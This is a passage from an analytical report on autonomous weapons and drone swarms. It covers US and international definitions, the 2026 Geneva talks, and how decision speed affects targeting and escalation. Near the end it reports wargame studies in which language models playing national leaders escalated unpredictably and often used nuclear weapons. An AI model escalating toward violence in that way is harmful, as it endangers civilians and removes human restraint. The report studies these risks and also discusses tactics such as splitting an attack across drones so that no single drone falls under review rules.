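| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Drones jam a radar |

The two defensive exemptions cover attacks on equipment, not people.

Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how the operator describes the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank, and let the software time each shot. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore carry out the order "destroy those six bridging vehicles", but "destroy any bridging vehicle in the valley" requires an autonomous weapon and normally the senior review.

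The distinction is clear at launch but may not stay clear. When the tanks in Just Security's example scatter, the directive provides no test for when they stop being the formation the operator selected. Drones that hunt them one by one may then work much like an autonomous weapon without having been reviewed as one.

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, cyber operations or mines. It binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that this leaves out the CIA, which has been active in American drone strikes. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

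### Who can change the limits

There seems to be no public record of a 2026 revision to the directive or of any waiver. In July, a Just Security article still argued that the directive's definitions needed an update. But the directive doesn't require the department to announce waivers, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none exist.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 did not rewrite Directive 3000.09, but it created a board that could waive requirements not set by statute. Because the directive is department policy, the board might be able to waive its requirements. The strategy also instructed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits.

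In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, though it did not oppose them in principle. The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, but that a supplier could not decide which lawful uses to allow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

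Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which lets senior officials approve a fully autonomous weapon. A supplier can withhold its product, but the department can look for another supplier. The department can also replace its own policy without a vote in Congress, as it did in 2023, but it cannot change the statutes and treaties that limit American forces.

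### Similar words, different definitions

The ICRC and the Pentagon both define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets by themselves once activated. But the ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's directive excludes them. The Pentagon's policy is to review autonomous weapons, whereas the ICRC wants a treaty that would ban those that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest.

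China has expressed support for a ban since 2018, but only on a narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it operates without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, it would add little, because indiscriminate weapons are already illegal.

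Russia's working papers from the same period describe an autonomous weapon as an uncrewed system, other than ordnance, that carries out its missions without any operator involvement. An attack drone that blows itself up might count as ordnance and so fall outside this definition. Russia accepts that people should keep control but wants each state to choose how.

The United Kingdom's 2022 defence AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. British doctrine from 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent, roughly as a lieutenant understands a commander's. The government has since declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons.

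Ukraine's views are easier to find in its practice than in formal papers. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a logical and inevitable next step. But in the Swarmer missions, a person still orders each strike.

The Swedish drone that chose and bombed an engineering vehicle in January 2026 shows how much the definitions matter. People had set its area and started its mission, and a pilot could have stopped it:

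| Definition | Would the Swedish drone fall under it? |
|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, though the ICRC might accept its use against a military vehicle with no civilians around |
| Pentagon | Yes, as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| China, "unacceptable" weapons | Probably not, because a person could stop it |
| Russia | Probably not, because people took part in the mission |
| United Kingdom, 2017 doctrine | Probably not, because it ranked targets without understanding a purpose |

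All five could therefore agree to ban or restrict "autonomous weapons" and still disagree about this one.

Even the order of the words "control" and "judgment" has caused disagreement. A transcript of United Nations talks in September 2026 shows that Greece preferred the earlier phrase, which the ICRC gives as "human judgement and control", to the new "control and human judgment". Greece accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The ICRC seems less attached to the term, since it wrote in 2024 that the principle of human control should guide a treaty even if the treaty did not explicitly require it.

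### The Geneva agreement

These disagreements mattered at a November 2026 conference in Geneva of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Any member can block an agreement.

The 18 December 2025 version of *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft that an expert group had spent years on, prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons to attack civilians and requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair restored "identify" beside "select and engage" a month later. This could affect which weapons the rules cover, since a person may identify the target while the software decides when to attack it.

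Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the draft called for human control without clearly banning weapons that lacked it. It also wanted negotiators to restore a deleted passage requiring the effects of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the ICRC's working paper, the July version contained similar language but no longer limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, as the December version had. It also did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC still considered the July version a strong enough basis for negotiations.

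About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to a Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Another Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, said the United States and Russia argued that existing law is enough. The Science Diplomat reported in November that the US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

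The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries left open whether the accord would be binding. The Swiss chair called the agreement a significant achievement. The Guardian said the treaty talks had collapsed, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, because the attempt to start negotiating a binding treaty failed but work on a text will continue.

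For now, the agreement places no new duty on commanders. Its value depends on whether the draft survives, and countries that want weak rules can still withhold their consent in 2028. Some observers therefore want to move the talks outside the convention. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s and got a strict treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left. The countries that build the largest swarms could likewise stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

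### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 November 2026, a day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between them on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives two versions of it, one that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

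The versions would affect a swarm very differently. If humans must be involved in any decision, someone may have to take part each time a drone selects a target. If they must be involved only in launching a major operation, the commander satisfies the rule by sending the swarm into the valley, and the drones can choose every target themselves. A small raid might not count as a major operation.

According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in December 2026, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". This wording is broader, and China's definition of an unacceptable weapon shows that it might rule out very little. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would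 work.

An earlier agreement, from November 2024, was more precise. Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. That agreement also had no means of verification, but it covered a single decision that everyone could recognise. "Involvement" in military decisions can mean anything from choosing a target to pressing a start button, and even individual approval can become a formality when reviewers are rushed.

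### Applying the rules to a swarm

| Rule or proposal | What it governs | Reconnaissance, jamming and decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Each attack, including those that the swarm might make later | A general duty to spare civilians, and the ban on perfidy |
| Directive 3000.09 | Each type of weapon, plus the time and area of its attacks | Unarmed vehicles are outside it, and jamming equipment needs no senior review |
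| Geneva draft | Lethal autonomous weapons and how forces use them | Not covered unless they form part of a lethal system |
| ICRC's proposed treaty | Types of target, and the length, area and scale of each use | Mostly not covered |
| Trump–Xi understanding | Either every military decision or only major operations | Unclear |

None of these rules clearly requires a person to approve each strike, except possibly Bessent's broader version of the Trump–Xi understanding. Only the ICRC's proposal includes an explicit limit on scale, which matters because a swarm can carry out many attacks under one order. For example, a limit of five strikes would have suited the order to destroy bridging vehicles.

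A swarm can also divide an attack so that no single drone looks like an autonomous weapon. Suppose an unarmed scout finds a truck and selects it as a target, and an armed drone flies to the position it receives and attacks. Neither drone both selects the target and applies force, but together they meet the Pentagon's definition, so reviewers would have to treat the swarm as one weapon system. Versions of the Geneva draft from 2024 and 2025 handled this better by describing an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components.

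The rules are much looser when no attack follows. The law of war defines attacks as acts of violence, so filming a road is not an attack. Jamming a radio usually isn't either, though jamming that brings down an aircraft might be. The general duty to spare civilians still applies, for example if a swarm's jamming would cut off ambulances. An unarmed decoy that draws fire towards a village also endangers civilians, but no rule on autonomous weapons covers it.

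Jamming can affect human control even when it harms nobody. Under Directive 3000.09, armed drones that defend a reconnaissance swarm are exempt from the senior review only if an operator can intervene to stop them. A jammer in the same swarm also needs no senior review, but if it blocks the operator's radio link, the operator can no longer stop the armed drones, and they no longer meet the condition for their exemption.

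## What faster decisions gain and what they risk

Requiring a person to take part in a decision slows it down. How much the delay matters depends on how long the other steps take, from first sighting a target to confirming that an attack has worked.

### Where the time goes

Suppose a reconnaissance drone sights a truck and a commander sends an armed drone after it. The table compares the sequence with one in which processing and decision are ten times faster (the figures are invented):

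| Step | What happens | Seconds | Seconds with faster processing and decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The first drone takes enough pictures | 60 | 60 |
| Processing | Software and analysts work out what the pictures show | 120 | 12 |
| Decision | The commander chooses what to do | 300 | 30 |
| Transmission | The order reaches the armed drone | 20 | 20 |
| Travel | The armed drone flies to the truck | 400 | 400 |
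| Assessment | The first drone checks the result | 300 | 300 |
| Total | | 1,200 | 822 |

The change saves 378 seconds, which makes the whole sequence 1.46 times faster (1,200/822), not ten times. Even instant processing and decision would save only another 42 seconds. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took. Halving the travel and assessment times would save 350 seconds, almost as much as this change.

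The size of a reported gain therefore depends on what the clock covers:

| What the clock covers | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing and decision | 420 s | 42 s | 10 times |
| First sighting to delivery of the order | 500 s | 122 s | 4.1 times |
| First sighting to the drone's arrival | 900 s | 522 s | 1.7 times |
| First sighting to confirmed result | 1,200 s | 822 s | 1.46 times |

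Saving a few minutes can still determine whether an attack succeeds. If the truck drives off 600 seconds after the first sighting, a drone that arrives after 522 seconds catches it, but one that arrives after 900 seconds is too late. If the truck leaves at 30 km/h just after the last picture, the faster sequence cuts the area where it could be from 154 to 47 square km. The extra speed makes no difference if the truck stays parked until evening.

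### What armies have timed

The largest claims are about Maven, the American targeting system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that computer vision, which finds objects in pictures, made targeting ten times faster, and that language models made it another five times faster. The fivefold figure comes from an unnamed official in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which draws on an extract from the book, reports that American forces went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. These figures measure volume, and a headquarters can handle ten times as many targets by working on more of them at once, even if each takes as long as before.

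The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war with Iran, according to a White House count in Klare (2026), *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, giving the same total and saying the operation used Maven. Some accounts report 13,000 strikes instead of 13,000 targets, but one target may need several strikes.

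The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, with over 1,000 on the first day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the pace settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. If Maven can really process 5,000 targets a day, something else must have limited the campaign, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions or the number of targets worth hitting.

It is also unclear how much of the pace was due to Maven. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". CSIS describes that total as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the American commander called the assault nearly double the scale of the 2003 assault on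 Iraq, which was carried out without Maven.

According to CSIS, the 2003 campaign's targeting cell for urgent strikes had more than 2,000 staff, and in exercises an Army corps using Maven matched the cell's performance with about 20 people. The saving in staff may be more impressive than the saving in time. Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

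In Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025), the head of the US agency that analyses satellite images said that in a recent exercise, one targeting cell took minutes instead of hours to go "from sensing to target engagement". This covers most of the sequence, but it is one cell in one exercise, with no exact times or error rate. He also said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. At that rate, a single commander would have 3.6 seconds per decision, while members of a 20-person cell who divided the work would have 72 seconds.

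The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* reports that Delta, Ukraine's shared digital map of the battlefield, cut the time between detecting and striking a target from about 20 minutes to between three and five. The figures come from one battalion's chief of staff. A New York Times report, *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, quotes him more exactly, as describing the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery shots. This excludes the search beforehand, as well as the shells' flight and the assessment afterwards. A Business Insider report reposted by JL (2025) as *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes* says the whole process often takes less than two minutes.

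Britain's equivalent is ASGARD, which a brigade tested in Estonia in May 2025. The head of the British Army said that "what took hours, now takes minutes" in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Fundamental lethality shift for British Army spearheaded by novel targeting tech 'ASGARD'*, but the release gives no measurements. According to Calibre Defence's *Project ASGARD* (2025), the time should be saved at headquarters, where officers used to brief one another in person on each target. Software now passes the target through legal review, estimates of civilian harm and the choice of weapon. ASGARD had not solved the problem of jammed radio links, and the Army still lacked munitions, which limits the benefit of finding targets faster. Rozouvan's *UK DIP 2026* (2026) reports that the British government nevertheless allotted another £1.8 billion to its targeting network in June 2026.

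### Trials that counted errors

None of these military claims includes an error rate. The US Air Force's DASH experiments are more useful because they compared people with and without AI tools on both speed and error. Breaking Defense reports that in the first experiment, software helped people deal with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors at about the human level.

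In the second experiment, in 2025, people and software matched aircraft and weapons to targets. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software was about 400 times as fast, but some of its plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gives the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An official release, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reported that the software was about as accurate as people.

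Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 90% were valid, a commander would still have about 30 invalid solutions per problem, and finding subtle errors takes expertise and time.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, in the third experiment, the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

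In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the colonel in charge discussed several ways the comparison favoured the software. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had carefully converted the briefing material into a form its software could use. The comparison was also between the best of several tools and people in general. Still, real crises are often stressful and unfamiliar, so some of these conditions are also reasons to want such a tool.

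Drafting plans is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how a staff produces a plan it can execute. If the other 12 took a total of 40 minutes, cutting the drafting from 19 minutes to one would make the whole process only 1.44 times as fast. A newer experiment also ran trials with and without companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no speed or error figures for it.

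### The case for speed

The usual argument for speed, drawn from Boyd, is that the faster side holds the initiative. The Strategist's *AI in theatre* (2025), part of a Microsoft-supported series, adds that countries facing China's larger forces can't win by outbuilding it and need speed and coordination instead. Speed may also stop an enemy from recovering. According to Klare, US military officials value Maven's speed because it helps American forces hit Iranian forces too quickly and continuously for them to rebuild.

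In an exercise in Germany, a Ukrainian team the size of a platoon stopped an American armoured brigade, according to Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. The Americans had far more firepower, but information moved through their formation too slowly. The author, an Army helicopter instructor, credits the Ukrainians' success to a shared live map, direct contact between crews, and commanders who had delegated the authority to act. This is one exercise, the article gives no timings, and the Ukrainians had years of experience with this kind of fighting. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain comes from removing handovers between people, which doesn't require machines to make the decision.

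James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any force that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. He imagines thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, fighting alongside millions of software agents that attack and defend computer networks. In this scenario, if one side slows down so that a person can intervene, the other destroys its forces during the pause.

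Lacey's claim assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. He expects it by 2035 at the latest and thinks it will keep improving itself during the war. He thinks AI specialised for war would have much the same effect if AGI doesn't arrive. His claim covers only the decisive early battles. The loser may refuse to give up, both sides may run out of drones and missiles, and soldiers would then have to take the ground. He wants humans to keep making the decision to start a war, although forces under attack could defend themselves without waiting for permission. He concedes that AGI may be brittle in situations outside its training.

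In Lacey's account, people would still write the commander's intent, but it would run to tens of thousands of pages and include every moral limit the machines are to respect. The U.S. Army wants the intent stated in a brief paragraph because soldiers already know much of what it leaves out. Lacey's version would in effect authorise attacks in advance, so the people writing it would have to foresee everything that might make an attack wrong.

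It is doubtful that every nanosecond matters in much of a drone war, so it doesn't follow that human intervention can only do harm, even if machines are better than people at every part of the fight. A drone 20 km away that flies at 120 km/h takes ten minutes to arrive, and a person can think while it flies. In the truck example, a 20-second human check would lengthen the faster sequence by about 2%, even if every other step waited for it.

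Lacey's argument is stronger for cyberattacks, jamming and close defence, where there is little or no travel time. It is also stronger for very large attacks, because a person who can check one drone's target in 20 seconds can't check 10,000. Even then, a commander can make fewer or broader decisions instead of leaving everything to the machines.

His evidence from Iran does not support his claim about human control. He cites Maven and the 13,000 strikes as signs of what is coming, but officers were supposed to review every target in that campaign. The campaign shows how fast a force can strike with people formally in the loop, though the reported failures before the strike on the school at Minab suggest that some of their involvement meant little.

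### When seconds decide, and when they don't

A drone flying at 120 km/h reaches a base 60 seconds after the base's radar detects it 2 km away. If an interceptor takes 25 seconds to reach the drone and the software takes 5 to recognise it, people have 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. One person who takes 20 seconds to approve each shot has time to approve a shot at only one drone. If 12 drones arrive together, the defenders need either to have authorised the software to fire at the whole group or to detect the drones much farther away.

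| Task | Time available | Value of deciding five minutes sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting down a nearby drone | About a minute | Decisive |
| Hitting a gun that fires and drives away | A few minutes | Often decisive |
| Attacking a fuel depot | Hours or days | Usually none |
| Planning a campaign | Weeks | None |

Slow forces can still be deadly to targets that stay put. In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) report that Ukrainian soldiers recalled that in 2022 the Russians took nearly three hours to open fire after detecting them. Yet by June of that year, Russian artillery was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day, because it had plenty of ammunition and the Ukrainians were still bunched together. This slow fire became less effective after the Ukrainians dispersed and began to destroy Russian ammunition stores.

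Russia had expected to do better. In 2014 and 2015 its units had often struck within minutes of finding a target, but over a small area that they could watch closely. The same approach failed across a much larger front in 2022, where quick decisions were of little use because Russia had too few drones and other sensors to locate targets.

American forces in the Iran war could strike thousands of targets in quick succession, but the war showed that the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations over 90 days, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Commanders who get target lists faster still have to judge whether destroying those targets will achieve the purpose of the war.

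### Deciding faster than the results come in

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the National Defense University, a US military college, argue in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that decisions have to keep up with a situation that changes while people decide. A commander who acts on one early look may respond to something that has already changed, but waiting for a complete picture may mean missing the chance to act. They were writing about efforts to influence what people believe and offer no measurements, but the point also applies to a swarm.

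In the truck example, the commander learns the result of an attack 720 seconds after deciding on it (20 for transmission, 400 for travel and 300 for assessment). Suppose the staff starts on a new target as soon as it finishes the last one, and has enough drones to attack them all. Before the first result arrives, the staff makes one more decision if each target takes the original 420 seconds, and 17 more if each takes 42 seconds.

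If the software mistakes a new kind of decoy for a real truck, the faster staff may send 18 drones after decoys before it discovers the error. If the software mistakes civilian trucks for military ones, the staff may attack 18 civilian trucks. Every unit running the same software can make the same error at once, which separate analysts probably would not do. To get the full benefit of faster decisions, the staff has to assess attacks faster too, or pause after the first few attacks of a new kind until the results are in.

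In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a remedy in which machines do the work that needs speed, such as watching and sorting, while people set the limits and keep the decision to use force. More frequent observation would help a person notice that the situation had changed, but it would help little if decisions arrived faster than the person could consider them. In an earlier article, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) allowed for this by proposing that the human role shift with the tempo and the risk of escalation. She also wrote that differences in decision-making ability and speed would prove decisive, so she agrees with Lacey that speed matters but disagrees about how to use it.

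### From a loop to "Predict-Act"

Sam White of the U.S. Army War College thinks automation is changing Boyd's loop into what he calls "Predict-Act" (White, 2026). In his account, software first merges observing and orienting into instant recognition, then begins to anticipate what the enemy will do. Finally, it predicts one outcome, gives it a confidence score, and acts if the score exceeds a limit someone set in advance. Nobody makes a decision between the prediction and the action, and the system may predict correctly without any understanding of why.

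He counts Aegis, Phalanx and Iron Dome, which defend ships and cities against missiles, as existing examples. Their software calculates where a missile will be and can fire without waiting for a person. But predicting a missile's path is mostly physics, and engineers can test it thousands of times. Predicting that an enemy commander is about to attack means guessing at their plans, with few past cases to learn from, and the commander may be trying to mislead the software. White's warning applies much more to predicting attacks than to predicting missile paths.

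Speed can also make a force predictable. Suppose a swarm always sends its nearest drones to any new radio signal within 30 seconds. An enemy who notices can switch on a cheap transmitter in the east and move through the west while the drones are away. A slower human staff might fall for this once, but would probably become suspicious after repeated false alarms. White fears the same trick on a larger scale, with false signals that provoke a pre-emptive action the enemy wants. The swarm would be harder to exploit, though a little slower, if it varied its response, kept some drones back, or needed a second kind of evidence before it moved.

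### How two fast forces could start a fight by accident

Two countries that patrol the same strait with armed swarms could start fighting without either government deciding to. Suppose a drone from country A loses its navigation and drifts to B's side. B's software predicts an attack and jams the drone. A's software classifies the lost signal as the start of an attack by B and fires at the jammer. B's software then detects a real attack and fires at the drones that launched it. Each response follows a rule that probably seemed reasonable when it was written.

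Faster decisions can make a conflict escalate more quickly. Suppose each reply is 20% stronger than the action that provoked it. If a reply takes 30 seconds, there are 20 replies in ten minutes, and the last is about 38 times as strong as the first action (1.2^20). If people take ten minutes over each reply, there is only one in that time, and it is 1.2 times as strong. The rule for retaliation is equally bad in both cases, but the slower pace gives somebody time to telephone the other side.

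CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes this fear of a "flash war", a name that recalls the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. Automated trading that day helped wipe out roughly a trillion dollars of value in minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, after an automatic five-second pause in one important futures market gave buyers time to return. The comparison is useful but limited, because hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can stop everyone at once, and deaths can't be reversed as most of the market losses were.

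### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a wargame run at RAND, an American research organisation, about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Players changed how much freedom their machines had, partly to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. This was a single exploratory game in which human players imagined how future machines would behave, so it shows that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is. RAND recommended games with other scenarios.

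More recent studies have often used language models as the players in wargames. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models in simulations of eight fictional countries. All five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict, and a few runs led to the deployment of nuclear weapons. The models are now old, the same model controlled every country in a run, and the study had no human comparison group.

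*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. The game was about nuclear use, which may have made it seem a more normal choice, and no real lives were at stake.

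These games tested the models' choices more than the effects of speed, because the players took turns. A better test of accidental escalation would give two pairs of automated forces the same rules and the same false alarm, have one pair respond within seconds and the other after a delay, and count how often each pair ended up fighting. It would also need human leaders who could intervene, since the fear is that they would intervene too late.

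### Ways to slow things down

Delays are most useful when they apply to retaliation and not to immediate defence. A ship can shoot down an approaching drone at once but wait ten minutes before attacking the place it came from. The launcher may drive away in that time, and an enemy who knows about the delay can plan around it. These risks are often worth accepting in a tense peace, but much less so during a war.

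A limit on retaliation can make an exchange of attacks die out, for example if both sides' replies are at most 80% as strong as the action they answer. One side's restraint may be enough. If side A's replies are 20% stronger than what provoked them and side B's are 20% weaker, each full round multiplies the violence by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it slowly shrinks. If A's replies are 30% stronger, the multiplier is 1.04, and B's restraint only slows the growth. Real attacks don't have an agreed strength, though, and A may consider a lost drone far more serious than B does. A limit that both sides can observe, such as no attacks on crewed ships or on land, would be easier to follow.

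White proposes that automated systems should default to restraint when uncertain, and that commanders should demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis but accept less in fast defensive fighting. The software's confidence score needs careful interpretation, because even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 suspicious movements is the start of a real attack, and that the software recognises 99% of attacks but also raises the alarm at 1% of harmless movements. It will raise about ten false alarms for every real one, so an alarm has only about a 9% chance of being right. White also wants specialist teams to try to fool their own side's systems, and staff to reconstruct by hand, in random checks, why the software recommended a plan.

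Incident channels let one side tell the other that a drone has malfunctioned. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement for their navies in 1972, which set rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea and provided for regular talks about incidents. The other side may not believe the message, because an attacker could also claim that its drones had malfunctioned. The sender can help prove the claim by recalling the rest of the swarm or giving the lost drone's position. The channel also requires enough time between the swarms' responses for people to talk. If it takes five minutes to find the right officer and explain what happened, two swarms that respond to each other every 30 seconds will have exchanged ten responses by then.

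## Whether decision speed or platform quality decides the outcome

How acceptable these delays are depends on whether a slightly slower force can still win. Boyd's best-known evidence for the value of fast decisions came from the Korean War, in which American F-86 Sabres fought Soviet-built MiG-15s, but that evidence is as much about the aircraft and pilots as about decisions.

### Boyd's Korean case

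At the end of the Korean War, the US Air Force believed that its Sabres had shot down ten MiGs for every Sabre lost. This puzzled Boyd, because the MiG climbed and accelerated better and often turned better. Robinson describes Boyd's explanation in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*. The Sabre's bubble canopy gave its pilot a wider view, which helped him observe and orient. Its hydraulic controls worked like power steering in a car, so he could switch quickly from one manoeuvre to the next. Boyd concluded that the Americans were completing their loops faster, until the MiG pilots could not keep up.

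But the canopy and controls are parts of the aircraft, so if they won the fights by helping pilots decide and act sooner, the better aircraft won. The case therefore can't show that decision speed matters more than platform quality. It also fits the later Sabres better, because only they had the most responsive controls.

Pilot skill is another possible explanation, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley* credits the American success to better training. Robinson cites an estimate by the historians Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson that the Sabres shot down 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet divisions, and about 9 against all the other MiG units. All these opponents flew MiG-15s, so the difference between the two aircraft can hardly explain such a wide gap. Skill probably accounts for much of it, but maybe not all, because the elite divisions left in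 early 1952, before the Americans had their largest numbers of Sabres.

Historians have also revised the overall ratio downwards:

| Estimate | MiG-15s lost for each F-86 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force, end of the war | 10 |
| Kenneth Werrell, 2005 | 8.2 |
| Dildy and Thompson, 2012 | 5.8 |
| Thomas McKelvey Cleaver, 2019 | 1.1 to 1.5 |

Cleaver found that American commanders accepted film of a MiG as proof of a kill even when nobody saw the plane go down. They did not count a damaged Sabre as a combat loss if it got back to base, even if it never flew again. In an interview with Tedeschi in *Korea, the First Jet War*, Cleaver describes the fights as far more evenly matched than the first reports suggested.

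Some of the real losses had little to do with anyone's decision cycle. At very high speeds, a design flaw could flip a MiG into a spin, and a Sabre pilot shooting at it at the time would probably claim a kill. American pilots also waited above Chinese airfields to catch MiGs taking off and landing. Two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses this way between January and August 1952. The kill ratio was also a poor measure of Soviet success, because the MiGs' main task was to stop American bombers. They often avoided the Sabres and still disrupted the bombing.

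Boyd reached Korea four months before the war ended, when Soviet pilots had become much less willing to fight. According to Hankins (2018), Boyd flew only as a wingman, protecting the lead aircraft, and never fired his guns in combat. When a critic questioned the Korean evidence in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the loop had come from flight tests of two prototype fighters. The theory may therefore be right even if the Korean case is weak, but it would then need other support.

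Boyd had earlier produced a theory of platform quality. Energy-manoeuvrability theory, which he developed with the mathematician Thomas Christie, compares aircraft by how fast they can gain height or speed:

rate of climb = speed × (thrust − drag) / weight

Suppose a fighter weighs 100,000 newtons and has 20,000 newtons more thrust than drag at 250 metres per second. It can climb at 250 × 20,000/100,000 = 50 metres per second, or use the same spare power to accelerate or to keep up its speed in a turn. Boyd compared American and Soviet fighters in this way at many speeds and heights. According to the editor's introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), he found every Soviet fighter more manoeuvrable than its American counterpart. Boyd, the best-known advocate of fast decisions, spent much of his career trying to get better aircraft, and he used the theory to influence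 the design of the F-15 and the F-16.

### The case for decision speed

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), written for the American think tank CSBA with DARPA funding, makes one of the fullest modern cases for decision speed. It argues that the US military relies on a small number of expensive units that each do many jobs, and expects to win by destroying enough of the enemy. It recommends instead confronting the enemy with several problems at once, faster than it can deal with them, to prevent it from achieving its aims.

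To do this, they would break up some large units into smaller ones with fewer functions. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace a group of three destroyers. The commander would set the tasks, and software would collect bids for them from the available units based on their position, speed and condition. If jamming cut off part of the force, the commander would work with the units still in contact.

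Clark and colleagues are less confident than the U.S. Army in mission command as officers now practise it. A junior officer who has lost contact with headquarters has no planning staff and may fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. Software could give that officer a wider choice of plans.

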